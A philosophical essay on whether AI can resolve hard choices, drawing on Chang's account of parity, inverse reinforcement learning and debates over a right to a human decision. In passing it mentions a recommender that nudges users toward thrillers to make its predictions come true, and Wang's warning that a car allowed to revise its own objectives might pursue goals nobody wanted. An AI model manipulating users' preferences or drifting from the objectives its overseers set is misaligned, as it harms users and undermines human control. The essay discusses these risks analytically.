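In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide decisions into prediction and judgment. They treat recent AI as an improvement in prediction. By "judgment" they mean working out payoffs, or how good or bad each possible result would be. This is much narrower than judgement in the sense of settling a case.

In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model, someone chooses between a safe action, which is equally good whatever happens, and a risky one, whose value depends on the circumstances. For example, you might be choosing between staying at home and going camping. You can get the chance of rain from a forecast, but you also have to work out how miserable a wet weekend in a tent would be, which takes effort. They find that prediction and judgement are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable,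 as long as judgement is not too difficult.

In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the same economists show that better machine prediction makes some types of human judgement more valuable and others less valuable. They also show that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would lead to better decisions.

In this model, people exercise judgement when nobody can write the objective as code. This division of labour could change if machines learned to work out payoffs. Peter Klein, who studies entrepreneurship, makes a stronger claim in Baylor University's *AI and Human Judgment* (2026). He distinguishes derived judgement, which works within goals that others have set, from original judgement, which involves setting the goals and accepting responsibility for the outcome. He thinks AI excels at derived judgement but cannot set the goals itself.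 On his view, a program could recommend a price for a café's coffee but could not decide whether the café should make as much money as possible or be somewhere pensioners can afford to sit all morning.

A language model could easily suggest the second goal to an owner who had never thought of it. Klein could reply that the suggestion becomes a goal only when the owner adopts it. That is true, but only because the owner has the power to set the café's goals, and a junior employee with the same idea would also need the owner's agreement. Klein also points out that AI cannot remove what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, where the probabilities can't be calculated. People face the same limit, so this does not show that they choose better.

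*Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026) takes the opposite side. It tries to put the claim that AI cannot show entrepreneurial judgement in testable form, and argues that the evidence is already falsifying it. A program that ran a profitable business would be good evidence against many doubts about machines, but weaker evidence against Klein, because whoever set up the test would have chosen profit as the goal.

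### Learning what people value from what they do

Machines may be able to work out people's goals from what they do, so that nobody needs to write the goals down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that aim to realise human values but start out uncertain what those values are, and learn about them by observing people's choices. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) explains the mathematical problem behind this, called inverse reinforcement learning. Given a record of someone's behaviour and circumstances, the machine looks for a reward function, a formula that scores results, under which the person seems to be trying to get a high score.

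The same behaviour fits many formulas. A man who smokes every day may want to smoke, or he may want to stop and keep failing. To tell these apart, a machine needs some assumption about when people's actions go against what they want. Goodman cites Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who argue that no method of this kind can find a reasonable reward function for a person without extra assumptions about what is normal or good.

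People may also form some of their preferences as they choose. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that the way researchers ask about preferences can reverse the answers. For example, people may choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. In such cases, people may have no settled preference for a machine to discover.

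A machine can also change the preferences it is trying to learn. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) uses film recommendations as an example. If you only moderately enjoy a thriller, the system can improve its predictions by learning from this and suggesting something else. It can also improve them by suggesting thrillers until you get used to them, since people often come to like what they see repeatedly.

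We could have an accurate list of someone's preferences and still not know what is worth wanting. A man may prefer to gamble away his wages every Friday, and a machine that learned this perfectly might help him do it. It could also learn that he wishes he did not want to gamble. But such wishes can be mistaken too. A woman whose parents made her ashamed of resting may wish she never wanted to rest. What people want, and what they wish they wanted, is evidence about what is worth wanting, but someone still has to assess it.

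A machine might also help people choose values. If there are facts about what is worth wanting, discovering them is a kind of epistemic reasoning, and machines could become better at it than people. A more interesting case for premise 1 is a choice where all the facts are known and neither option is better.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose the patient has found out everything she wanted to know. Surgery would mean five nights in hospital and might leave her with the injury. Radiotherapy is gentler, but she would have to travel to the hospital every weekday for weeks. Each is better in some ways, and after a lot of thought neither seems to her at least as good as the other overall.

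She might conclude that the treatments are equally good. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Ruth Chang uses what she calls the small-improvement argument to show that this need not follow. Applied to the patient, it goes like this:

1. Surgery with five nights in hospital is neither better nor worse for her than radiotherapy.
2. Surgery with four nights in hospital is better for her than surgery with five.
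3. Surgery with four nights is not better for her than radiotherapy.
4. If surgery with five nights and radiotherapy were equally good, anything better than that surgery would also be better than radiotherapy. Surgery with four nights would then be better than radiotherapy, which contradicts step 3.
5. So surgery with five nights is neither better than radiotherapy, nor worse, nor equally good.

Options that really are equal behave differently. If you don't mind whether you get a £10 note or two £5 notes, and someone adds a penny to one option, you should take that one. Likewise, if the patient gave each treatment a single score and the scores tied, even the smallest bonus for a shorter stay would put surgery ahead.

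Chang concludes that there is a fourth way for two options to compare, which she calls being on a par. A difference in weight must favour one side or be zero, but she thinks a difference in value can be considerable and still favour neither side. For example, two essays may both deserve a B but be good in very different ways, one original but careless and the other thorough but dull. The patient's treatments can still be compared, since radiotherapy would clearly be better if surgery left nearly everyone with the injury.

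### Other explanations of hard choices

Steps 1 and 3 are claims that neither treatment *is* better, but the patient notices only that neither *seems* better. Suppose you are looking at two trees in different fields and can't tell which is taller. If one grew by a centimetre, you still couldn't tell. One tree is probably taller and you don't know which, so your uncertainty is no reason to think their heights stand in a fourth relation.

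A few philosophers think all hard choices are like this. Chang replies that we have authority on some matters. In her example, you are choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to you right now. You try both, and neither tastes better. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but still neither tastes better. If you suspect the improvement was too small to notice, you can add more cream until the pie is definitely better than it was. Chang thinks the same could be true of a choice between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches, if all that matters is which hurts more in your own judgement.

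The extra cream does not fully answer the objection. It is easier to compare a pie with the same pie plus cream than with a sorbet, so a difference large enough to notice in the first comparison might be too small to notice in the second, as with the trees. Chang's reply works best if tasting better to you is only a matter of how the two desserts seem to you, but the patient's choice involves much more than how things seem to her now. So the desserts may show that parity is possible, but not that her treatments are on a par.

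John Broome explains hard choices by vagueness. A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and counting his hairs would not settle the question, because "bald" has no sharp boundary. "Better for this patient" may have no sharp boundary either, so it is neither true nor false that surgery is better. Chang objects that it is reasonable to settle vague matters arbitrarily, so vagueness fails to explain why hard choices are hard. But some vague matters are serious. Maturity has no exact starting age, yet it matters a great deal whether a country lets people vote at 16 or at 18.

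The options might also lack a common unit of value, but Chang points out that this alone doesn't make a choice hard. No unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet nobody would struggle to say which contributes more to a good life.

Joseph Raz goes further and holds that some options can't be compared at all. In his example, someone can have a pear or a banana, and neither is better. He thinks she can rationally choose the pear because she wants it, even though that desire played no part in the comparison. Chang replies that if the chooser's desire is relevant to which fruit she should choose, it should have counted from the start, and the pear may simply be better. If it is not relevant, bringing it in later changes the question. Raz could answer that a choice is rational if there is a reason for it and no stronger reason against it, which does not require a ranking.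 Chang denies that this is enough, because she thinks choices between incomparable options fall outside practical reason.

These explanations have very different consequences for machines:

| Why the choice is hard | Is one treatment better? | Would more evidence settle it? | May the patient toss a coin, according to Chang? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Yes, or they are equal, but she doesn't know which | Yes, if she can get it | Yes |
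| Vagueness | It is neither true nor false that one is | No | Yes |
| Incomparability | No, and they can't be compared | No | Yes |
| Parity | No, and they are not equal | No | No |

If the patient just doesn't know which treatment is better, her problem is epistemic and premise 3 covers it. A machine that had learned from thousands of similar patients might be able to tell her which one is. On the other explanations, there is no hidden answer for the machine to find. But if she may decide by tossing a coin, a machine may toss it for her. The case for a special human ability is therefore strongest if Chang is right both about parity and about what people can do when they face it.

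### Whether a program can recognise a hard choice

Goodman argues that parity prevents AI from resolving hard choices. Machine learning requires an objective function, a formula that reduces each possible result to a single number. Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. When two options are on a par, neither is better and they are not equally good, so Goodman concludes that no such formula can represent them.

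Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, partly agrees. A driverless car may score each possible path for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, multiply each score by a weight, and take the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights by testing them in different scenarios. The car will always find a best path or a tie, but the totals do not show when another reasonable set of weights would have favoured a different path. Wang calls this the identification problem.

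Some systems avoid choosing weights by listing every option that no alternative beats in one respect without being worse in another. Engineers call this list a Pareto front. Researchers made one for policies on how far to send donated livers. Sending livers further gives patients in different regions more equal access, but it takes longer and costs more. The researchers left the choice among the listed policies to people. Such a list rules out bad options but does not show which of the remaining choices are hard, because two options both stay on it even when one is better in an important respect and the other only in a trivial one.

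Wang thinks we would distrust an agent that never found a choice hard. He takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. If the student had found this easy, we would think something was wrong with him, but that is because it would suggest he didn't care about his mother. A program can make trade-offs easily without overlooking anyone, and Wang acknowledges that nobody requires older software to find choices hard.

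His other worries are more serious. If several sets of weights are reasonable, developers who build in one have settled a question of value without showing that they did. And a machine that learns from people's choices will misread hard ones. Someone who books a holiday in Lisbon rather than Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it only after further thought, and the booking record is the same in each case.

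Wang suggests a remedy that gives the program several sets of weights at once. It counts one option as better only if every set agrees. The patient's case shows how this could work. Suppose that she could reasonably score life with the injury at either 70 or 80, and that one night less in hospital adds 0.2 to the score for surgery. With the cure and injury rates from the original example, the totals are:

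| Score for life with the injury | Surgery | Surgery, one night less | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 86.4 | 86.6 | 86.1 |
| 70 | 84.6 | 84.8 | 85.7 |

Surgery with the shorter stay scores higher than ordinary surgery in both rows. But both kinds of surgery score above radiotherapy in the first row and below it in the second. The program would therefore report that neither surgery nor radiotherapy is better, and that a shorter stay improves surgery without settling the choice, which is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. A much larger improvement, worth 1.5 points, would put surgery ahead in both rows, so the choice would no longer be hard.

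So Goodman has found a limit on systems that give each option one number, but machines don't have to work that way. Even with this remedy, somebody has to decide that 70 and 80 are reasonable scores and that 20 is not. The program's table also doesn't distinguish parity from ignorance, because it would look the same if exactly one of the two scores were right and nobody knew which.

Language models complicate this further because they readily describe a choice as hard and explain what is good about each option. Wang replies that a model in such a conversation is playing the role of a decision-maker, since it has no interest in seafood or Gaudí's buildings. This is less convincing when the model books the flight itself, because it has then made the choice, even without those interests. Wang also argues that behaviour alone can't show whether a model has recognised that neither option is better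 or is only uncertain which one is. But people's behaviour alone can't show this either. We usually learn that a friend finds a choice hard because she says so, and we need some further reason to believe her and not the model.

### Committing and drifting

If the treatments are on a par, the facts about them do not determine which one the patient should choose. Chang thinks people can still have a reason to choose one, because reasons can come from two sources. Given reasons come from facts outside the will, such as radiotherapy's lower risk of injury. Will-based reasons come from the person. When the patient commits herself to something, she creates a reason she did not have before.

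Suppose that she plays the cello, and the injury would make it painful to sit for long. This was already a given reason for radiotherapy, and the treatments were on a par even with it counted. If she now commits herself to continuing to play, the fact that radiotherapy would protect her playing gives her an additional, will-based reason, and she may then have most reason to choose radiotherapy. Another patient facing the same facts could commit herself to putting the illness behind her quickly and have most reason to choose surgery.

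This seems to count the cello twice, which is what Chang accused Raz of doing with the pear. Chang answers that a reason consists of a fact and its source, so the same fact can give someone two reasons. Raz's defenders might give the same answer.

A commitment in this sense differs from a promise because nobody else has to accept it, and the patient can withdraw it a moment later. Given reasons also limit what a commitment can do. The patient can't make a worthless herbal cure the right choice by committing to it, because the cure is clearly worse than either treatment. Similarly, people can't give themselves good reasons to murder.

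Instead of committing, the patient could drift. She might choose surgery because the surgeon had the first free appointment, without committing herself to anything about it. Chang says that law schools are full of people who drifted there because it seemed safe or would please their parents. Drifting is not irrational, since the options are on a par, but in *Ruth Chang*, an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she said that it "would be a shame". Drawing on Hannah Arendt's remarks about people who went along with the Nazis without conviction, Goodman suggests that drifting can be evil when the ethical stakes are high.

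However, Chang writes in *Human in the Loop!* that it is never permissible to settle a hard choice by tossing a coin merely because of how the options compare, though someone might have another reason to do it, such as saving time. Tossing a coin treats the options as interchangeable, but the treatments differ in ways that matter to the patient.

This is hard to reconcile with drifting. If she may choose surgery because that appointment came first, it is unclear why she may not choose it because the coin came up heads. Wang thinks a coin is a perfectly good way to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, and that seems right for a holiday. But the stakes don't fully explain when a coin is suitable. If two equally good surgeons could perform the same operation on the same day, the patient could reasonably toss a coin between them, even though her life was at stake. That favours Chang's view that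 a coin suits equal options better than very different ones.

### Whether commitment creates a reason

It is also possible that commitment only records a decision. Chang argues otherwise by comparing commitment with stipulating what a word means. If a mathematician writes that she will call certain numbers "lonely", that is what the word means in her paper because she says so. In trying to stipulate a meaning, she assumes that people can do so. Chang thinks that someone who wills something to be a reason likewise assumes that people can make it one. But such an assumption can be false, as it is when someone casts a spell to bring rain.

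Ordinary reasons may explain most of the effects that commitments seem to have. Once the patient has decided on radiotherapy, she tells her employer, arranges lifts to the hospital and stops lying awake. Changing her mind would now mean undoing those arrangements and perhaps losing sleep again. These are given reasons, and a machine could include them in a calculation.

The two explanations differ about the first minute after she decides, before anything else has changed. The surgeon calls and offers her one night less in hospital. Before she committed, the treatments were on a par even with this improvement. If her commitment created a reason, she may now have most reason to refuse the offer, but if it only recorded her decision, she can switch to surgery without making a mistake.

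Philosophers could reasonably disagree about that phone call. Chang's view also makes the difference smaller than it appears, because the patient can withdraw her commitment and would then no longer have the reason it gave her. But to do that she would have to stop putting herself behind her playing, which is a bigger change than deciding she would like an extra night at home.

Relationships may be a better example for Chang. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a 2025 talk at Oxford in which Chang said that by committing to Harry, you make him the best person to spend your life with. If you have drifted into living with him, he remains on a par with Tom or Dick. This explains well why a devoted partner does not reopen the question whenever somebody equally suitable comes along. But people in a long marriage also have many given reasons to stay, including shared memories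 and the pain that leaving would cause.

### Committing for someone else

Chang accepts that machines can predict how we would commit in a hard choice, but she denies that this is enough. Suppose a program predicts, with near certainty, that the patient will commit herself to the cello, and books her radiotherapy before she has thought about it. If Chang is right, the reason that would make radiotherapy the better choice doesn't exist until the patient commits herself, even if the program's prediction is correct.

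*How to prevent AI from taking over the world* (Chang, 2021) makes a similar objection to Russell's proposal. If we create some of our values by choosing, a machine that watches our behaviour cannot find those values before we choose. Russell could reply that his machine can update its model of our values after each choice, but the update would come too late for a choice that the patient makes only once.

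Chang told Cherwell that letting AI settle our hard choices would be like doing everything our parents wanted. The parents may mean well, and the career they choose may be no worse than the one we would have chosen, but we would become the version of ourselves they had in mind.

The comparison is good, but it shows that people have this problem too, since parents cannot commit for their children. Likewise, neither the patient's doctor nor her sister can create her will-based reasons for her. So the argument supports letting the patient choose for herself, but it doesn't support having a doctor choose for her instead of a program.

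A machine might commit for itself. For example, a program could find two options on a par, pick one at random, and from then on add five points to any option that resembles it. It would then behave as consistently as a person who had made a commitment. Wang would say that the program had picked an option without resolving the choice. To resolve a hard choice, in his sense, an agent must form a preference it did not have before by deliberating, and change itself in the process. He calls this the resolution problem, and says that no known technology lets machines change their objectives as people change their desires. Some systems can adjust their own reward formulas, but they do so by procedures that people designed for human purposes.

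The last point is weaker than it looks, because parents often bring up a child with definite purposes in mind, and the child's later commitments are still her own. Wang's requirement that the agent change by deliberating is a better argument, since the program above changes by chance. It is less clear how researchers would recognise such a change in a machine. Chang holds that a commitment is not a belief, a desire, an intention or a plan, so finding states like these in a machine would not convince her that it had made a commitment.

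Even if a machine could commit, its commitment would give the patient no reason to do anything. Her sister may care deeply about music, but that doesn't settle how much it matters to the patient to keep playing. If the patient decided to adopt the machine's commitment, the commitment that counted would be her own.

Chang therefore wants machines to recognise hard choices and refer them to us. Wang objects that a driverless car can't hand over to its passenger every time two paths are on a par, because the delay could kill someone. A car could pick arbitrarily in such cases, or its developers could let it revise its own objectives. Wang warns that a car allowed to revise its objectives might pursue goals that nobody wanted.

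Many important choices also affect people who would commit themselves differently. Goodman's example is an employer who wants a hiring program to treat men and women fairly. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. If the program accepts exactly the qualified applicants, every qualified person has the same chance regardless of sex, but men get 60% of the jobs. If it accepts 50 men and 50 women, both groups get the same number of jobs, but at least ten qualified men are rejected and at least ten unqualified women are hired. Each result fits something people mean by fairness, but no program could satisfy both definitions here.

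Goodman thinks that such definitions are on a par, and that only people can commit to one of them. But two definitions can conflict without being on a par. One may be better for this job, or better given why fewer of the women are qualified. Disagreement between people doesn't show that the definitions are on a par either, since each side may believe the other is wrong. If Goodman is right, somebody in the company has to commit to one, and the applicants will have to live with a commitment they didn't make.

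### What a machine can add

Villiger asks how far AI can help people choose rationally, and sorts choices into easy, hard and transformative. He sets aside bias and other faults to consider what AI could do at its best. In an easy choice, the person could in principle work out how the options rank, and AI helps by finding options and improving predictions.

Villiger thinks AI can help someone commit in a hard choice. Suppose that becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher are on a par for you. A conversation with a language model might lead you to realise that you want to be someone who takes responsibility for other people. Or the model might write that a philosopher pursues the truth whether or not it is useful, and you might recognise this as something you want to stand for. He holds that the reason becomes yours when you endorse it, even though a machine produced the words. Just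 doing what the model recommends would not be a commitment.

This seems right, since people adopt reasons from friends and novels too. But endorsing a reason may be easier than Villiger suggests. If the model would have argued just as well for medicine, and you would have endorsed that argument just as readily, then your career depends on which argument it wrote. One safeguard is to ask it for the best case for each side before endorsing either.

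A machine may also fail to detect that the choice is hard. If you commit to tennis when it is on a par with football, you will go on choosing tennis, as you would if you had always preferred it. If you drift, you may play tennis one week and football the next, as you would if you didn't care which you played. Villiger suggests programming AI to look for signs of parity, such as options that offer very different kinds of value, and to tell the user when it finds them.

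### Choices that change the chooser

Transformative choices are hard to make rationally for another reason. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that we can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, and that these experiences may also change what we care about. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. Before having a child, you can't know how good it would be for you, and afterwards you may no longer miss the parties you gave up. You therefore can't work out the expected value in advance.

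Villiger raises several problems with the obvious response, which is to ask people who already have children or let a machine collect their reports. Scores for how much people value something have no common scale, so another parent's 80 may not mean the same as yours. Verbal ratings such as "rather liked" are easier to collect, but people may use the words differently.

Bioethicists have proposed a more personal tool, which would predict the treatment preferences of patients who can't speak for themselves. It would use the patient's own emails and social media posts as well as data about similar people. Villiger imagines using such a tool to decide whether to have children. Your data might show that you watch a lot of baby videos. But the tool could learn something from this only by relying on a generalisation, such as that people who watch these videos tend to value parenthood, and that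 generalisation comes from other people. He concludes that the tool can use other people's values about parenthood, or your values about other things, but not your own values about parenthood.

That limits the evidence for the prediction, but the prediction can still be accurate. A friend who has known you for years also judges from how you have behaved in other situations and how parenthood has affected other people, and you might be wise to listen. Villiger supposes, for the sake of argument, that the predictions are perfect. Even if you knew exactly how your values would change, you still would not know which values to use.

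The patient's treatments could raise the same problem, since living with the injury may be unlike anything she has known. Suppose she now scores life with it at 60, largely because of the cello. A machine correctly predicts that if she has the injury, she will take up other things and come to score that life at 85. With the same cure and injury rates as before, the totals are:

| Score for life with the injury | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
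|---|---|---|
| 60, by her present values | 82.8 | 85.3 |
| 85, by her later values | 87.3 | 86.3 |

The patient's present values favour radiotherapy, but the values she would have after the injury favour surgery. Philosophers have proposed several rules for weighing present against future values but disagree about which is right. If one of the rules is correct, a machine might eventually help show this. Until then, she has to decide how much her future self's contentment should count, and neither her doctor nor the machine can find the answer in her records.

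## Why a human decision might matter even when a machine decides as well

According to Premise 4, human involvement has distinctive value only where machines are no better than people. To test this, suppose a machine decides as well as a person. Could anyone still have a reason to want the person to decide?

If a machine decides as well as a person, many familiar complaints about machines no longer apply. For example, Cox mentions Catherine Taylor, who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her file. Nobody corrected the error until one conscientious person looked into it. Her case is a good reason to improve such systems or have people check them, but not to avoid a machine that makes no more mistakes than people do. A reason to prefer a human decision even then must concern something besides the quality of the result, perhaps the person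 affected, the person who would otherwise have decided, or the community they both belong to.

### Bearing the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka discusses people who already have duties to those they decide about, such as doctors and judges. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Judges owe defendants, and doctors owe patients, what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect. People can claim this respect simply because they are human moral agents.
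2. When a decision could change someone's life, this respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight" of it. That person must endorse the decision for this particular defendant or patient, aware of what it will mean for their life.
3. Only a moral agent can do this. AI systems are not moral agents of the right kind, because they lack self-consciousness and emotions and do not share human vulnerability.
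4. A person who only reports a machine's output has not endorsed it, and so does not bear its weight either.
5. So when a machine decides and a person reports the result, nobody bears the weight. The defendant or patient does not get the respect they deserve, even if the decision was correct.

Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public debate should settle which ones.

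Step 2 is the least familiar part of the argument. Suppose two women each get four years in prison for the same kind of fraud. Ana's judge read her file, listened to her and lost sleep over the decision. Beth's judge typed her details into a program and read out the answer. If Beth finds out, she will probably feel wronged, although her sentence is the same as Ana's. This could be because her judge took a risk with her life, since he would have read out "forty years" just as readily. But suppose the program never makes such mistakes, and the judge knows it. Beth can still complain that the man responsible for deciding her sentence never thought about her. Anyone who finds this complaint reasonable has some grounds for accepting step 2, and anyone who doesn't will reject it. Susienka's article appeals to much the same reaction.

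Susienka also argues that a machine cannot really judge an individual, because it works from data about other people, and that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". This goes too far, because a patient who hears that a treatment works for nine in ten people like her has learned something about her own prospects. Experienced doctors, too, rely on what happened to earlier patients.

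Step 3 might become false if machines changed. Susienka replies that even if a machine could bear the weight, we would still have to ask whether to give that weight to an agent without the obligations we have to one another. But a judge new to a town has no history with its defendants, and takes on her obligations to them when she takes the job. Susienka would have to explain why a machine that could bear the weight couldn't take on obligations in the same way.

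Susienka's argument also sets a high standard for people. A judge as rushed as the clerk with forty files may not bear the weight of any case. If the argument is right, defendants have a claim to a judge with enough time to think about them.

### Being judged by a fellow citizen

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, holds that we are right to care about how decisions are made as well as their results. He thinks a cancer patient may care only that her diagnosis is accurate, not whether a person or a machine made it. But in criminal sentencing, he thinks using a robot judge would sacrifice an important ideal of reciprocity among fellow citizens, even if its sentences were less biased than a human judge's.

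Tasioulas says little in this essay about what reciprocity involves, but the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson have developed a similar idea, which they call role-reversible judgment. A human judge has to obey the laws she applies, and could one day stand trial under them. This matters even if a machine decides as well as she does, because nobody should have this kind of power over others without being subject to it too. Being subject to the law might also make her more careful, but that would only improve the quality of her decisions, which we are supposing a machine can match.

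The ideal fits some courts better than others. A wealthy judge who fines people for sleeping in doorways is subject to the same law but is unlikely to break it. A jury drawn from the whole town comes closer to the ideal, since any juror and the defendant could have been in each other's place.

### The claim to a better decision

Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) gives the best-known argument against such a right. As Cox presents it, Huq begins by observing that people put their own judgements into any machine before it assesses a case. So someone who demands a human decision must want human judgement at a particular moment, after the machine has assessed the person concerned.

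Huq then examines the reasons for wanting a person at that moment. One is bias, but people are biased too, and the solution may be to fix the machine. Another is dignity, but a human administrator can treat someone as a number as easily as a machine can. A machine might also respond quickly to a claimant who would otherwise wait months for her benefits. In each case, Huq thinks, people really want a decision that meets certain standards, and whether a machine can meet them is a technical matter. He concludes that people have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, one that takes proper account of due process, privacy and equality.

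Such a machine may still do badly in unusual cases. Cox gives the example of a driverless car that handles squirrels well but not kangaroos. A human driver might handle a kangaroo better, but people tend to swerve for squirrels and end up in a ditch. Where squirrels are common and kangaroos are rare, the machine may be the better choice overall.

Huq's reply works well for people who want a human because they expect a fairer or more careful decision, but it doesn't answer Beth, who complains that nobody thought about her. Huq could say that a hurried judge wouldn't have thought about her either, but that shows only that some human decisions also fail to give people what they want. He also made an exception for decisions involving morally charged judgements, which he thought machines should not make. Cox points out that this exception rested partly on what machines could do in 2020, before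 language models could write a plausible discussion of an ethical question. If it rested only on technical limits, it would weaken as models improve.

### Judges who are unsure what they ought to do

Many of Huq's opponents argue that a person is entitled to know why a court ruled against her, and that a learned model cannot provide that explanation. It may produce a good justification, but one that may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Cox replies that conscientious human judges often can't give an explanation that matches how they reached their decisions either.

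In her example, a driverless car is speeding towards a crowd. A security researcher called Turner hacks into it and makes it swerve, and it hits a cyclist called Primo, who sues her. The judge thinks two theories of what he ought to do are each 50% likely to be right. One says that Turner must pay because she used Primo as a mere means of saving others, and the other says that saving the public is a complete defence. Both imply that the case is obvious and that deciding it wrongly would be a serious mistake.

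Cox argues that the judge may rationally toss a coin. If it favours Turner, the judge should write that saving the public is a complete defence and not mention the coin. Under both theories the case has an obvious answer, so a ruling that relied on a coin would be wrong. The reasons in the judge's opinion will therefore not be what settled the matter for him. Cox holds that the same is often true when judges resolve their uncertainty in more sophisticated ways.

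A critic could reply that judges ought to be candid. If either theory requires a judge to give his real reasons, then keeping quiet about the coin is also wrong under that theory. Cox's example works only if, under both theories, the reasons in the opinion matter but whether they moved the judge does not. Many cases are also easier than this one. A judge who cancels a parking fine because the sign had fallen down can say exactly why she did it. Cox answers, correctly, that her explanation won't show how she would decide a harder case, but the driver doesn't need to know that. Cox has shown that human judges cannot always give an explanation that matches their real reasons, but in easy cases they may still do so more often than a learned model can.

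Because of the same uncertainty, Cox objects that Huq's side assumes people know what "better" is. Designers usually respond to this uncertainty by choosing the most plausible theory and building it into the machine, which Cox thinks is a mistake for two reasons.

A machine that follows only the more plausible of two theories may take a needless risk. Suppose that theory allows either party to win a case, while its rival says that only the plaintiff should. Ruling for the plaintiff is right on both theories, but the machine might rule for the defendant.

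The other reason is that theories can disagree about how much is at stake. Suppose we are 90% confident in a theory that favours the defendant, but on which ruling for the plaintiff would be only a minor mistake, with a cost of 1. We are 10% confident in another theory, on which ruling for the defendant would be a terrible mistake, with a cost of 100. (The costs are invented.)

- Ruling for the plaintiff: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
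- Ruling for the defendant: 0.1 × 100 = 10

The expected loss from ruling for the defendant is about eleven times as high, but a program that follows only the favoured theory would still rule that way. Cox warns that we can't always do this calculation, because two theories may not measure mistakes on the same scale.

This is a good objection to a machine that follows a single theory, but engineers could give a program several theories and a degree of confidence in each. Cox notes that some are already working on machines that are uncertain about their objectives. Some human judges also stick to one theory for their whole careers. So her argument doesn't establish that people decide better than machines, but it does undermine the assumption that a machine decides as well as a judge, because there is no agreed standard for comparing them in cases like Primo's.

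Cox would ask how many cases each choice should cover instead of comparing people with machines. We could settle our uncertainty once, with a rule for thousands of cases, or reconsider it in each case. She thinks a general rule is probably unavoidable for driverless cars, since there is no time to deliberate before a crash. Hearing the hard cases may be much of a court's purpose. A lawyer might raise something that a general rule's designers never considered. But deciding each case separately also makes two people in the same position more likely to get different results.

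### What the person deciding could lose

Someone who relies on a machine may also lose some authenticity. Karlan argues in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making* that decisions made with an algorithm's help are often inauthentic. He adopts a definition on which people decide authentically when they act on ideals that they "reflectively and sincerely" accept at the time.

His main example is Hallie, a hiring manager who wants to find a good candidate and treat every applicant fairly. She receives over 250 applications and uses a program to reduce them to 15. She interviews six people and hires someone who does the job well. But the program may have rejected equally qualified people because of some irrelevant feature of their CVs. If so, Hallie has unknowingly acted against her commitment to fairness. If an assistant had made the selection, she could have asked him why, and if he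 had said he wanted "the right kind of people", she could have refused his list. She can't question the program in this way, and the company that sells it says that its workings are a business secret.

Karlan thinks inauthentic decisions are most likely when the decision is complicated, the algorithm is opaque and contributes substantially to the decision, and the user knows little about the algorithm.

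However, Hallie's program does worse than she would by her own standard of fairness. If it applied that standard as well as she does, her values and her decision would match again, so most of the example supports using better programs. The argument tests premise 4 only when people have commitments about *how* they decide. A manager who has resolved to read every application herself breaks that resolution by using the program, even if it picks the same 15 people she would have picked.

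Authenticity may also have little value on its own. In another version of the example, Hallie doesn't care about fairness and is happy with an assistant who wants the right kind of people. Her decision is then fully authentic, but Karlan sees nothing to admire in it.

Karlan also describes Georgia, a graduate student deciding whether to leave philosophy for law school. She wants to read a fair range of views, but some law schools have secretly paid a search engine to favour articles that recommend law. Even if everything she reads is accurate and law would suit her very well, she hasn't heard both sides as she intended.

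Georgia might also be wrong about what sort of choice she has made. In 2006, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" for a choice that changes who you are, that you can't take back, and that you make fully aware of what you are giving up. She contrasted it with drifting, which means getting to the same place by small steps without noticing that you are making a big decision. Georgia could believe she has opted for law when she has really drifted into it by clicking on whatever came up next. Good advice doesn't prevent this, since someone can drift into an excellent career.

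People may also lose the ability to decide without the machine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found growths that can turn into cancer in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. If the AI did cause it, hospitals have a good reason to make sure doctors keep practising without it, but that reason is about how well patients will fare when the machine is unavailable.

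Susienka thinks that people who hand over their moral decisions degrade their own dignity, even if nothing breaks down, because taking responsibility is part of living well. That may be a good reason for Georgia to think through her own career. It is a much weaker reason for a judge to keep sentencing other people, since the purpose of sentencing is not the judge's moral development.

### Officials who answer to citizens

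A judge needs authority as well as good judgement, as Moor's distinction between ability and power implies. A passer-by who knew the right sentence for a burglar would have no authority to impose it. In a democracy, that authority comes from an office that citizens have created and can change. Someone who loses a case can think the judge was wrong and still accept the ruling, because she can appeal and has as much say as anyone else in how the courts work.

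Tasioulas thinks taking part in collective decisions has a value beyond producing better ones, because it affirms that citizens are free and equal. Suppose a government replaced elections with a program that predicted every vote perfectly. The same people would win and pass the same laws, but citizens would no longer be governing themselves. Anyone who objects to this sees a value in human decisions that doesn't depend on the result.

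Susienka borrows the philosopher John Dewey's idea that democracies break down when citizens lose their sense of "effective responsibility". She also thinks that applying the law to particular people makes us ask whether the law is right. A judge who has to send a nineteen-year-old to prison under a mandatory rule may conclude that the rule is cruel and say so publicly. If a program imposed the sentence, perhaps nobody would have to face that question. Its designers could have it report harsh results, but somebody would still have to read the reports and care about them.

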